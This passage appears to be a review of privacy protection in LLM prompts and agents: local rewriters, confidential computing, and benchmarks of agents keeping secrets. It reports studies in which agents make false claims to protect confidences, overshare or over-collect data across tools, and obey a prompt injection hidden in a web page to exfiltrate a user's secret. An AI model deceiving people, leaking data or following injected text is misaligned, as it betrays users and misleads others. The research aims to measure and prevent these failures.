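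In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) reply to an earlier version of this view by arguing that people cannot give up their privacy by accident. They think people keep a right over information that they didn't know others could infer and would not have wanted to reveal. Their main case is Samaritans Radar, an app that a suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014 to scan public tweets for signs of distress. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but people protested, and it withdrew the app nine days after launch.

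Including "my therapist" is wrong under both views. Mainz's principle covers only information that the manager obtained legitimately, and Maya never authorised that phrase. The views differ about the appointment, because Rumbold and Wilson would protect Maya if she had not realised what mentioning it suggested. The assistant can anticipate the manager's conclusion, so it should warn her. If she still wants to mention the appointment, she is no longer revealing anything by accident, so an evaluator needn't decide whether the manager may draw that conclusion.

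Guesses from stereotypes are harder to handle, because they can change what a reader believes without being good evidence. Models also make such guesses. *DAIQ* (2025) tests whether models attribute a gender or race to users who have asked neutral questions, and describes cases where they do so with no evidence in the text. A model that guesses this way, if used to test for leaks, would report them in emails that reveal nothing.

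Comparing the email with a control removes many of these false alarms. If Maya's manager believes that anyone who asks for a day off each week must be mentally ill, he will believe this about Maya after reading either version, so the added leak is 1. An evaluator can require a minimum level of evidence for the remaining guesses, as PDC-Bench does by leaving stereotypes out of its main results. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) has its guesser rate its own certainty on a scale where 4 means an indirect clue and 5 means clear evidence in the text. Counting only ratings of 4 and 5 would keep a guess based on "my therapist" and drop one based on Maya's name or tone.

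Under that cut-off, an email that plays on a prejudice could still escape being counted as a leak. If the assistant wrote that Maya has been "a bit fragile lately", her manager might conclude much more from it than a careful reader would. The phrase isn't in the control, Maya didn't authorise it, and it isn't needed for the request. An evaluator who knew that her manager was likely to read it that way would have good reason to count it as a leak.

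## Rewriting a prompt before the provider receives it

If Maya wants to keep her depression from the provider as well as from her manager, she needs a local rewriter, a program on her device that edits the prompt before sending it. Most local rewriters work in three steps.

1. The rewriter removes, blurs or replaces what the provider must not learn.
2. The provider's model, which researchers call the remote model, answers the edited prompt.
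3. A program on the user's device puts withheld details back into the answer, or combines the answer with the original prompt.

Maya's edited prompt might read: "Please write to my manager and ask for Thursdays off. I have a medical appointment every Thursday, and you can tell him that. I can't accept a pay cut." The rewriter also has to delete her instruction about the depression, since the instruction itself reveals it.

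The third step can create a new leak. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a program that puts withheld details back into the remote model's answer to make it more personal. This is useful when only the user will read the answer, but in Maya's email, restoring those details could reveal the depression to her manager even though the provider never learned of it. The local program therefore has to check the prompt against her marks for the provider and the finished text against her marks for the manager.

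### Replacing details with placeholders

The simplest rewriters replace each private detail with a label such as "person" or "phone number". Microsoft's *Presidio* finds these details using text patterns, checksums and a model that recognises names, but Microsoft warns that it may still miss some. In 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a similar program small enough to run on the user's own computer. It recognises eight categories: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It achieved an F1 score of 96 per cent on a standard test, but it has no label for health details such as Maya's depression. Developers can retrain Privacy Filter or add their own rules to Presidio. A rule that removed every illness would protect Maya here, but would spoil any prompt in which she wanted medical advice.

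Placeholders are easy to reverse. PromptGraph, a program by Gu, Wan and colleagues (2026), keeps a private table on the user's device that links each placeholder to the original text. When the answer arrives, the program replaces a placeholder with the original text only if the placeholder's identifier is in the table and it passes further local checks. If the remote model has altered or invented a placeholder, the program leaves it unresolved. This keeps the program from inserting a private detail in the wrong place, but the user may get an answer with gaps.

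Hiding a value doesn't necessarily hide what it was about. A provider that receives "my psychiatrist is treating my [condition]" could still infer that the condition is probably psychiatric. When PromptGraph hid values in prompts, with Llama 3.1 8B as the remote model, simulated attackers recovered the exact values in 4.5 per cent of cases but inferred the type or meaning of the sensitive information in 34.7 per cent. For simple pattern masking, the figures were 8.7 and 70.0 per cent.

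A rewriter can also replace a true detail with a false one. Liu and colleagues compared replacement with deletion on 384 prompts, each containing five sensitive statements, and used a scoring model to rate the answers. When the user wanted a task done, false health details did far more harm than deletion because the remote model relied on them. When the user wanted personal support, replacement worked slightly better than deletion because it preserved an empathetic tone. Changing "depression" to "asthma" might be harmless in a request for Thursdays off, but it could be dangerous in a question about medication.

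### Asking a local model to paraphrase

A local language model can instead write a new prompt that asks for the same help in more general terms. In PAPILLON, a system by Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), a local model writes the prompt for the remote model, then combines the remote model's answer with the user's original request. The researchers tested it on user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They chose prompts about job and visa applications, financial and corporate matters, and quoted emails, because people tend to include names and companies in these.

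An LLM judge compared each final answer with ChatGPT's original answer. The quality figures below are the share of final answers that the judge rated at least as good.

| Method | Quality | Private details sent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with the full prompt | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini with a redacted prompt | 77.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone, on the user's side | 81.5% | None |
| PAPILLON with both models | 85.5% | 7.5% |

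The redacted prompts produced worse answers than the local model did by itself. PAPILLON did better than either, but it beat the local model by only four percentage points and sent 7.5 per cent of the private details to the provider. For many of these prompts, the user could have relied on the local model alone and got an answer nearly as good.

PAPILLON sometimes removed too much. One user wanted a formal email about a job application to a named company in a named city, and said that a CV was attached. PAPILLON rewrote this as a request for an email to "a company", omitting the city and the CV, and the final answer was worse than ChatGPT's. In another case, the user wanted an email rewritten, but the local model sent the remote model a question about cheap transport. Li and colleagues also note that their test concentrates on explicit identifiers, and that medical conditions and sexual preferences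 are harder to extract. PAPILLON's 7.5 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would reveal a detail like Maya's depression.

### Training a rewriter on what the task needs

Huang and colleagues train a rewriter to judge each detail by whether the remote model needs it. For example, the rewriter should keep a peanut allergy in a request for hiking snacks but remove it from a request for a program that renames files. Their benchmark, DelegateCI-Bench, has 3,167 prompts, with labels on the passages that are essential to the task and on the sensitive passages that are not. A typical prompt has about four of each.

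For most of the 2,217 general prompts, a program first chose the subject, the task, and the essential and non-essential details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a natural prompt containing them, and GPT-4o tried to identify which details were essential and which were not from the text alone. The researchers kept the prompts for which GPT-4o's answer closely matched the program's choice. They added 345 real prompts from WildChat, which GPT-4o labelled. The other 950 prompts are medical exam questions to which GPT-4o added irrelevant personal details.

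Some of the labels follow crude rules. In the invented prompts, the program never marked a sensitive detail as essential to a translation or a summary. A rewriter that learned this rule could delete the personal details from a letter the user wanted translated in full.

The rewriter is a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, which the researchers trained with GRPO. The lowest reward, for any leak or empty output, is −1. Otherwise, the reward is

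*R* = ρ^α × min(1, e^(1 − *n*/*m*))

where ρ is the share of essential passages kept, α is a constant between 0 and 1, *n* is the length of the rewrite, and *m* is a target length set for that prompt. Because α is less than 1, the first few passages earn the most, which helps the rewriter to improve early in training. The second factor stops it from padding the text to pick up more essential passages. A rewrite of twice the target length gets only about 37 per cent of the reward it would otherwise have earned.

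The next table compares the methods with Qwen 2.5 7B as the model on the user's side and GPT-4o as the remote model. Accuracy refers to the answers to the medical questions.

| Method | General prompts with a leak | Essential passages kept, general | Medical prompts with a leak | Essential passages kept, medical | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.8% | 95.3% | 64.2% |
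| PAPILLON | 6.9% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 80.6% | 59.0% |
| The tool by Ngong and colleagues | 7.6% | 50.1% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 49.0% |
| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 59.8% | 4.2% | 71.0% | 62.0% |

The trained rewriter leaked 2.2 per cent of the non-essential details in general prompts and 1.5 per cent in medical ones. On general prompts, PAPILLON leaked slightly less and kept slightly more of the essential details, but it did much worse than the trained rewriter when it had to use a local model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The trained rewriter also did much better than PAPILLON on medical prompts.

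Presidio leaked something in nine out of ten general prompts, but on medical prompts it leaked less than the trained rewriter and kept more of the essential passages. This is presumably because the details that GPT-4o had added to the exam questions were mostly of kinds on Presidio's fixed list.

Huang and colleagues also retrained their rewriter with parts of the reward removed. Without the penalty for leaks, it largely copied the prompt, and the share of general prompts with a leak rose from 8.0 to 49.7 per cent. Without the reward for keeping essential passages, that share fell from 8.0 to 3.3 per cent, but the rewriter kept only 29.9 per cent of the essential medical passages, down from 71.0 per cent.

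### Why one test found leaks in 8 per cent and another in 68

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini judge the rewrites, and it found at least one type of leak in 68.4 per cent of the trained rewriter's output. This is far higher than the other test's 8.0 per cent, or 4.2 per cent for medical prompts, because the two tests count different things.

The automatic test, which combines token coverage with a similarity score, checks only the passages labelled non-essential, and skips any that share words with an essential passage. The judge checks for any sensitive information from the original prompt and uses the list of non-essential details only as a hint, so it can report a leak when the rewriter correctly keeps a detail that the task needs.

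One user wanted advice on telling a partner about their father's schizophrenia, and mentioned being out of work and using up their savings. The rewriter removed the money worries and kept the schizophrenia. This passes the first test, but under its instructions, the judge could count the schizophrenia as a leak.

The judge also looked for leaks that the automatic test is poorly suited to finding.

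| Type of leak | Share of the trained rewriter's outputs |
|---|---|
| Sensitive detail copied almost word for word | 23.0% |
| Sensitive detail paraphrased | 2.2% |
| Sensitive detail that a reader could infer | 8.0% |
| Several clues that together could identify someone | 39.6% |

Combinations of clues account for much of the total, but at least 28.8 per cent of the rewrites had another type of leak. Some of the combinations are probably harmless, since the exam questions describe patients whom nobody could identify. The judge found leaks in more of the other methods' outputs: 70.4 per cent for the tool by Ngong and colleagues, 76.4 per cent for PAPILLON and 86.2 per cent for Presidio.

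Neither figure measures how often the rewriter would break a user's marks. The 8.0 per cent probably understates the rate for someone who wants to prevent inferences, and the 68.4 per cent overstates it for someone who is happy to share whatever the task needs.

The judge also checked for invented sensitive details and found them in 6.6 per cent of the trained rewriter's outputs and 9.2 per cent of PAPILLON's. In one medical question, a child suddenly turned pale and stopped running. The rewritten version added that the child had been playing with a pet Chihuahua. That detail is probably harmless, but an invented illness could lead to a bad answer or leave the provider with a false record about the user. Searching only for the original private details would miss such errors, so the local program should also check that everything in the rewrite follows from the original prompt.

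### Using the user's marks instead

A user's marks show which details the provider is allowed to receive, but not which ones the remote model needs. A rewriter that follows the marks needs both pieces of information.

| Mark for the provider | The task needs the detail | The task doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | Withhold it and find another way to do the task | Remove it |
| Authorised | Keep it | Keep it |
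| Unmarked | Keep it, unless a norm excludes the provider | Remove it if it is sensitive |

In Maya's email, the mention of depression is protected and unnecessary, so the rewriter can remove it. The debts are unmarked and also unnecessary, and removing them has no downside for her. Using necessity labels alone would give much the same result.

The results differ when the task needs a protected detail. Suppose Maya has told her local program that the provider must not learn about her depression, and then asks whether she can take a cold remedy with her antidepressant. A rewriter trained on necessity would keep the antidepressant in the prompt. The reward would also need to change so that it penalizes leaks of every protected detail, including those the task needs. It currently exempts leaks that share words with an essential passage, which makes sense if necessity is the standard but could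 allow the disclosure Maya has forbidden.

One option is for Maya's local program to answer the question itself, though how much this lowers the quality of the answer depends on the task. On the general prompts in DelegateCI-Bench, a judge rated Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as at least equal to GPT-4o's in 89.9 per cent of cases when it worked alone, and in 95.3 per cent when it had GPT-4o's help through the trained rewriter. On the medical questions, Qwen was right 47.3 per cent of the time alone and 62.0 per cent with help, while GPT-4o was right 79.5 per cent of the time when it saw the full question. Both small and large models have improved since, but the pattern suggests that a local model could easily write Maya's email and might be a poor source of advice about her medicines.

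The program could also ask Maya whether it may send the name of the antidepressant for this one question. Sending the name of a similar drug instead would not be a good compromise, because it could produce the wrong advice and would still expose information about her. Ganesh and colleagues point out that even an altered medicine name reveals a lot about the user's likely condition.

If she refuses, she may have to accept a worse answer. The program could ask the remote model which cold remedies often interact with prescription medicines, and leave her to check the list herself. It should tell her that it asked only this general question, because if she thinks the prompt mentioned her antidepressant, she could take the answer as reassurance that a particular remedy is safe.

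For some tasks, the program can disguise the problem. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) describes a system that turns a task into a mathematical form and then into a different story, so a question about medical supplies might seem to be about something else. The story is needed because the structure of the mathematical form can still suggest the original purpose. The remote model solves the disguised problem, and the local program translates its guidance back. This approach suits planning and calculation, but it can't help much with Maya's question, because the answer depends on which drugs she takes.

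### Finding private passages without marks

Some rewriters are designed for users who have already identified what to protect. *PrivacyRestore* (2024) lets users choose the private passages, on the principle that people should decide what happens to their own information. If they can't or won't choose, it uses automatic redaction. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) searches through possible rewrites of each private passage, one passage at a time. It finds those passages by matching the text to a description of the user.

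Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) that expecting users to mark sensitive passages is impractical, because people often lack the expertise to recognise what counts as sensitive in medicine or law. Their program, DAMPER, finds the passages in four steps.

1. In training, it learns groups of similar private passages from medical and legal texts that people or programs have already labelled.
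2. It splits a new prompt into short segments, compares them with these groups and chooses the field that fits best overall.
3. It treats the segments closest to that field's groups as private, and sets the cut-off where the similarity scores divide most clearly.
4. It rewrites those segments with some randomness in the choice of words, and copies the rest unchanged.

On a mixture of medical and legal questions, the remote model answered 88.5 per cent correctly when the prompts were not rewritten. This fell to 79.7 per cent when DAMPER rewrote passages that were already labelled, and to 78.3 per cent when it had to find them itself. With another rewriter, using DAMPER's detection instead of the labels reduced accuracy much more, from 59.6 to 49.6 per cent.

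The accuracy of the remote model's answers is a weak test of detection, because missing a private passage can help the model answer. DAMPER's differential-privacy guarantee covers only the passages it detects, and any it misses reach the provider unchanged.

Detection is difficult for other programs too. The small model that Liu and colleagues trained found 72.7 per cent of the sensitive statements in their test. Even in the mode that prioritises privacy, 40.5 per cent of the statements stayed in the prompts, though not all of these were mistakes, because the task needed some of the details.

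The labelled passages also reflect somebody else's idea of what is private. In one example from the DAMPER paper, "cough up blood" and "fatigue" are private, but "cough" is not. This may be a reasonable medical standard, but a patient who has called in sick with a cough might want to hide the cough as well as the fatigue, or might not mind revealing any of the symptoms. Maya doesn't need medical expertise to know that she wants to hide her depression. Automatic detection would be more useful for suggesting passages she may have overlooked, with her own marks taking priority. Profile-DP already starts from the user's own choices, although it applies them to a stored profile.

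### The case against one tool for every prompt

Ganesh and colleagues argue that no single tool can protect every prompt well. They look for five properties: strong protection, good answers, low cost, the ability to adapt to different fields, and ease of use. They think some of these will always conflict.

Formal privacy guarantees can conflict with good answers. Methods that offer these guarantees usually work on the numbers that represent a text inside a model. Two prompts can have similar numbers and still reveal very different things, so these methods have to hide more than necessary to be safe. Tools that edit the words themselves can preserve the meaning, but they offer no such guarantee. Encryption could in principle let a provider run a model on a prompt it cannot read, but this is still far too slow for large models.

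The other conflict is between adaptability and ease of use. A tool that redacts names is easy to understand, but it can't distinguish names that matter from those that don't. A tool that handles every context correctly would have to ask users about roles, purposes and recipients. Ganesh and colleagues illustrate this with three invented people. Tao wants help with casual emails, for which simple redaction would work well. Sasha handles confidential company documents, for which redaction is too weak. Avery is planning for a marathon and mainly wants to avoid targeted advertising, so Avery would accept rough answers in return for stronger protection.

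They accept that an imperfect tool may be better than none, but worry that it could make people overconfident and lead them to share more. More than half of the 31 papers they reviewed didn't discuss their methods' limitations, which makes overconfidence more likely. The risk is plausible, but they don't measure how people behave with such a tool.

Ganesh and colleagues' argument is most persuasive against tools that apply the same standard to every prompt. A single rewriter that follows marks can apply a different standard each time, because the user supplies it. Sasha's company could protect client names, while Tao left them unchanged. But somebody still has to make the marks, so the conflict over ease of use remains. How serious it is depends on whether a few well-chosen questions can replace a long list of rules. Ganesh and colleagues claim the conflict is permanent, but they support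 this mainly with an analogy to product design.

They recommend testing tools in particular uses, teaching people about the tools' limits, and separating applications with different privacy needs. ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare are examples of this separation. Keeping health conversations apart from other data could reduce misuse within a company, but the company would still receive them, so it would not satisfy a user who has excluded the provider as a recipient.

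### Hiding the prompt from the company that runs the model

Rewriting makes the user choose between privacy and a complete prompt. Confidential computing is designed to avoid this choice by letting the remote model process the whole prompt without letting the company read it. The model runs in a protected area of the processor, and the hardware blocks the machine's operator from looking inside. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a signed report showing that the expected software is running there. Microsoft offers such a service, and OpenAI and Anthropic are working on similar ones.

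This would let Maya ask about her antidepressant by name without telling the provider. However, an assistant that searches the web or books appointments has to send information out of the protected area. The provider may also need some information to investigate abuse or faults. For these cases, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues propose a rule called "confine or declare" in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026). The user's information stays inside the protected area unless the system first records exactly what it will send, to whom and why, in a record the user can read later.

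CORDE keeps records of disclosures in a second protected area. The program that runs the assistant can't send anything until that area confirms it has stored the record. Checks on the user's side prevent the provider from showing the user one set of records and keeping the real ones elsewhere. In a test with many requests to outside services, recording the disclosures added only 0.44 per cent to task time.

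In a demonstration, a user tells an assistant a secret and asks it not to share it. Later, the user asks when a café opens. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the assistant follows it. Its answer gives only the opening hours, but the record shows that the secret was sent, and where. An investigating program inside the protected area then finds the cause and reports it to the provider without revealing the secret.

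CORDE made this leak visible only afterwards, and only to a user who read the records. Shiina and colleagues leave prevention to other defences. Users also have to trust the hardware makers and either inspect the software or rely on someone who has. The researchers assume that the provider will avoid deliberate abuses that leave a trace, and they exclude some technical attacks, such as inferring information from how long a calculation takes.

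A local rewriter and a protected server therefore fail in different ways. If the rewriter removes the mention of Maya's depression, the remote model can't reveal it by mistake, but it can't take it into account either. A model on a protected server can use it to give her better advice, but could also mention it in the email to her manager. A record of the email would show her the leak only after he had received it, so she would still need an assistant that follows her instructions.

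## Testing confidentiality instructions in conversations and agent work

Sometimes a task requires giving a model a detail that it should keep from somebody. Maya might want her assistant to allow for her depression when it plans her week, but to keep it out of everything her manager reads. A local rewriter can't remove the detail because the assistant needs it, so her privacy depends on the model following her instruction or on something outside the model stopping a leak.

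### Who can read each kind of output

An assistant can write a protected detail in several places besides the email. For each one, the evaluator has to find out who can read the text and whether the user marked the detail as protected from any of them. Maya has protected her depression only from her manager, so the verdicts are as follows.

| Where the assistant mentions it | Who can read it | Does it break her mark? |
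|---|---|---|
| A reply to Maya | Maya and the provider | No |
| The email, or a draft of it | The manager | Yes |
| The model's reasoning | The provider, and anyone who receives the full output | Only if the manager receives it |
| A tool call, such as an entry in a leave form | The tool's operator and everyone who can open the record | Yes, if the manager can open it |
| A message to another agent | That agent, its provider and the person it works for | Yes, if it works for the manager |

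Her mark covers only her manager, so the norm still applies to other readers, such as human resources.

In PrivacyBench, Staab and colleagues similarly had LLM judges check only actions that changed something in the user's accounts or communicated with other people, so reasoning that reached nobody didn't count. Six models without special protection avoided privacy failures in 68.1 to 89.5 per cent of individual tasks, but in only 13.0 to 52.9 per cent of whole sequences. A sequence has about six tasks, so if failures were independent, the models would avoid them in roughly 10 to 52 per cent of sequences. The low figures for sequences therefore seem to come mainly from the number of chances to leak.

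### Keeping a secret honestly

A confidentiality instruction is harder to follow when somebody asks for the reason behind a request. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated this situation in a company where agents acting for four employees had to divide two tasks. Alice and Carol each had to take one, and one of the tasks meant working with Bob. Both had told colleagues in confidence that they avoided Bob because of harassment and sexist comments, and their agents could read those messages. Another agent kept asking anyone who declined a task for "the actual obstacle".

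An agent trying to keep Alice from working with Bob could give the real reason, which would betray her confidence, or give a misleading one. It could also refuse to explain, which was honest and discreet but left the work unassigned unless Carol's agent conceded. Or it could accept the task with Bob, against Alice's wishes.

The experiment tested seven open-weight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen families at three levels of instruction, with 140 agents at each level. "Misdirected" means that an agent passed off a true consideration as its real reason.

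| Confidentiality instruction | Disclosed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misdirected only | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Medium: do not reveal or hint at private matters | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strict and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The last three columns don't add up to 100 per cent because some agents never tried to avoid Bob. An agent could also both disclose the preference and deceive, and at least 30 per cent must have done both when given no instruction.

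The strict instruction prevented almost all leaks, but about 69 per cent of the agents that received it deceived the other participants, compared with 59 per cent with no instruction and 76 per cent with the medium one. Adding a confidentiality instruction therefore increased deception, but making it stricter did not.

If Maya's manager asks what her appointment is for, an assistant could protect her secret with a false answer ("physiotherapy") or an honest one ("She'd prefer to keep the details private"). Neither answer would count as a leak, so to detect the false one, an evaluator also has to compare the reasons an assistant gives with the facts it had. Taraz and colleagues did this by checking agents' claims against the messages and calendars the agents had read.

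Adding "never lie on Alice's behalf" to the strict instruction barely changed the rates of false claims and misdirection in five of the models. The agents' reasoning suggests why. Of the 41 agents that made false claims under the medium instruction, 20 had first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false, and 18 of those then argued their doubt away.

Agents that leaked had often checked their message first, but usually only for names. In a typical message, an agent wrote, "the pairing on that ticket is a hard constraint for me". This names nobody, but everyone in the channel, including Bob, could work out whom Alice wanted to avoid. In each of the 38 leaks where the researchers read the agent's reasoning, the trigger was procedural, such as an approaching deadline or a direct yes-or-no question.

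The researchers also tested two closed models with the medium instruction, using 20 agents for each. Claude Opus 5 rarely disclosed the preference, but 11 of its agents misdirected and another 4 made false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed it more often, but 11 of its agents made no deceptive statement. Claude Opus 5 would therefore rank above GPT-5.6 Sol on leak rate but below it on honesty.

These rates come from one scenario, which the researchers designed to leave the agents no good option. They told the agents not to wait for approval or hand the decision to someone else, and only 16 of the 70 open-weight runs with the medium instruction ended with both tasks properly staffed. Maya's assistant, by contrast, could ask her how to answer. The experiment still gives a strong reason to test assistants with follow-up questions, because a single email puts much less pressure on them to explain.

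### When other agents share secrets

An agent may also be less discreet when the agents around it are sharing private details. For *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) built a simulated social network on which 2,533 agents posted for 25 simulated days. The agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and each had a profile of about 97 private facts about an invented user. A reply revealed private information 12.8 per cent of the time when the previous reply had done so, and 1.6 per cent when it had not.

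The researchers call this contagion, but the topic of the conversation could explain much of it. More than 16 per cent of posts in the introductions community leaked information, compared with under 2 per cent in some technical communities, so two leaks in a row may only mean that both agents were introducing themselves.

In a second experiment, the researchers placed one agent at a time on a frozen copy of the network. The copy had five versions, four of which contained extra, highly rated posts in which other agents casually discussed their users. Half the runs included an instruction not to disclose private information. Across all versions, this instruction reduced the number of leaking posts and replies from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,889 to 2,194 for GPT-5 mini and from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

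The instruction therefore helped GPT-5 far more than the other two, but none of the three followed it completely. The totals combine runs with and without the extra posts, so they don't show how much those posts weakened the instruction. Measuring that effect would require comparing instructed agents in the two settings. Priyanshu and colleagues describe their leak counts as an upper bound because the judge only approximated contextual integrity.

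A comparable test for Maya would be a group email in which colleagues explain their own absences. If two of them have just mentioned illnesses, her assistant might treat it as normal to mention her depression. Her confidentiality mark would still apply, whatever the others chose to share.

### Private details in the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide this text from users. According to *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can still expose it by using a prompt injection, an instruction slipped into the model's input, to make the model repeat its reasoning in the answer. The paper therefore tests whether models can follow privacy instructions in their reasoning as well as in their answers.

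The tests used two data sets. In PasswordEval, the model holds confidential information that it may give only to a user with the right password. It must never write the password or include the confidential information in its reasoning. PEEP contains conversations between users and chatbots with the private details labelled, and the model must not repeat those details anywhere. A program searched the reasoning and the answers for the labelled text. This rule is clear, but it misses paraphrased secrets.

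Before any extra training, Qwen 3 14B's final answers were free of leaks in 99.9 per cent of the PasswordEval checks, but its reasoning was free of leaks in only 11.8 per cent. To reduce these leaks, the researchers trained two adapters, which are small sets of changes to the model's weights. One made the model better at following instructions in its reasoning, and the other did the same for its answers. The model used the first adapter while reasoning and the second while answering. None of the training examples concerned privacy. Many were maths solutions rewritten to follow instructions such as "reason in bullet points".

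This method, called Staged Decoding, raised the score for Qwen's reasoning to 90.0 per cent, while the score for its answers stayed above 99. The combined score rose by 51.9 points, the largest gain in the study, all from the reasoning. On PEEP, the reasoning score rose from 18.0 to 85.6 per cent, but the answer score fell from 94.8 to 90.1.

The method also lowered Qwen 3 14B's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 45 to 28 per cent. In Qwen 3 1.7B, the smallest model, it lowered the PasswordEval score for final answers from 74.2 to 23.3 per cent. The study covered six Qwen and Phi models with at most 14 billion parameters, so it can't show how the large hosted models of late 2026 reason about secrets.

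As long as Maya's manager sees only the email, private reasoning is an extra safeguard rather than part of her mark. Readable reasoning is also useful, since Taraz and colleagues relied on it to find agents that knew their claims were false. Puerto and colleagues warn that some kinds of training on reasoning could make it less useful for monitoring a model.

### A separate permission for each tool

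An agent that uses several tools for a task has to decide what each tool should receive. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, call this purpose-bound privacy. They make a grid of the task's private details and tools, then mark which tools need which details. Here is part of their example for a hospital visit.

| Detail | Registration | Payment | Prescription | Message to patient | Handoff to staff |
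|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Symptom | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Last digits of payment card | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Status of the visit | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Each "no" marks information that the agent could disclose to a tool that doesn't need it. The main privacy measure is the share of these possible disclosures that the agent makes, counted over all its tool calls. Writing a symptom in a tool's "notes" box counts as a disclosure if that tool is not supposed to receive the symptom.

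Nine agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, worked through 1,150 invented business tasks. They scored 92 to 98 out of 100 for task completion, but made 16.5 to 28.6 per cent of the forbidden disclosures. The rate was 51.4 per cent for support tickets and 34.8 per cent for handoffs, which usually need only the status of a case and the next step.

In one hospital case, GPT-5.5 largely respected the limits during the identity check and the clinical steps. It then copied the patient's name, phone number, symptom, insurance type and card digits into an administrative summary and a handoff note. An evaluator who read only the agent's final message could easily miss this, because the message might not repeat what the agent wrote in those records.

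The agents never saw the grid, so these results measure how well they judged what each tool needed, not how well they followed a user's instructions. The labels are also based on what the task requires, and a user might be happy to authorise more. But a user could use the same grid to mark what each tool may receive. Maya might allow only the dates in her leave form and only "unavailable" in the shared calendar, but let the email to her manager also mention a medical appointment.

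Newer models still overshare. In October 2026, *AgentCIScope* reported tests of 12 agents on 936 tasks involving email, documents and other applications. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, leaked at least one protected detail in 32.5 per cent of tasks, the lowest rate. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 94.4 per cent. In one case, an agent running GPT-6 Astra included a sensitive background check in an update to a hiring manager about a job candidate.

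These agents protected obvious identifiers best. On average, they leaked credit-card information in 17.1 per cent of cases and personal preferences in 84.7 per cent. The researchers wrote the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

### What an agent looks up

An agent can collect private information without revealing it to anyone the user was worried about. In one case from the *PrivacyPeek* benchmark, an agent needs two blood-test results. It can request only those fields or the whole patient record, which also includes a national identity number and a home address. If it fetches the whole record but reports only the results, the person reading the report learns nothing extra. The benchmark still counts this as collecting information outside the task's scope.

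Acquiring the record may also be a leak, depending on who receives it. If the model is hosted, the provider receives the record, so the agent has created a flow from the hospital to the provider that the task did not need. An evaluator should judge that flow on its own under the user's marks or the norm. Once the agent has the record, a later mistake could also reveal the address, so the evaluator should count acquisition and disclosure separately.

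The benchmark tested ten models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,182 cases. The models acquired information unnecessarily in 6.8 per cent (Llama 3.2 3B) to 52.0 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4) of cases. Llama's low rate is less impressive because it completed only 54 per cent of the tasks, compared with 86 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

A privacy instruction in the system prompt reduced the rate from 20.6 to 11.8 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2 to 36.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Confidentiality labels inside the records were less dependable. When the researchers asked a follow-up question after each task, five of the ten models revealed protected details at least three percentage points more often in cases with such labels than in cases without them. The researchers conclude that the labels often backfire, but they compared different cases, so some of the difference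 may come from what the records contained.

### Asking the model or restricting it from outside

A model instructed to keep information confidential can still disclose it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" policies and advises against relying on them where a program could enforce the same rule. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) similarly distinguishes a warning in the prompt, which only describes a boundary, from removing the data before the model sees it or blocking a forbidden action afterwards, which can enforce one.

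Instructions do have advantages. Maya can write one in a sentence, and a capable model can apply it to wording that no programmer anticipated. They also seem to work much better when they state the actual rule. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes designed to tempt it to break a policy. The agent broke the policy in over 98 per cent of episodes when it had not seen it, and in 13 to 15 per cent when it had. In PrivacyBench, where agents had to work out for themselves who was allowed to know what, a basic privacy prompt changed the share of tasks without a failure by at most 3.2 percentage points. The two tests differ in many other ways, but the contrast supports letting users state their marks instead of just asking a model to be careful.

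PrivacyFlow, a method from Staab and colleagues, makes the model plan before acting. The model traces where each piece of information came from, considers what the recipient already knows and could infer, and then shares less, blocks the action or asks the user. The method raised the share of completed task sequences without a detected violation by 22 to 55 percentage points. Letting the model ask the user can help it complete more tasks properly, but gives some of the work back to the user.

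Agents can still violate policies when a second model checks their actions. *AgentPolicyForge* also tried GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 as separate guards to check the agent's proposed actions. Violations occurred in 10 to 17 per cent of episodes with the untrained guards it tested, about the same as when Claude Sonnet 5 policed itself. A guard trained for the job reduced this to about 8 per cent. These are not leak rates, because the policies covered more than privacy.

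A conventional program can apply a rule without exceptions. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) puts one between a model and a clinic's documents. The program checks the requester's role, whether they have an authorised relationship with the patient, and the document's label. The model receives only documents that pass, so it can't reveal the others, however someone words the request. In a test with 24 invented people and 105 documents, the program followed its policy for all 2,520 combinations, but the test didn't assess whether the policy was a good one.

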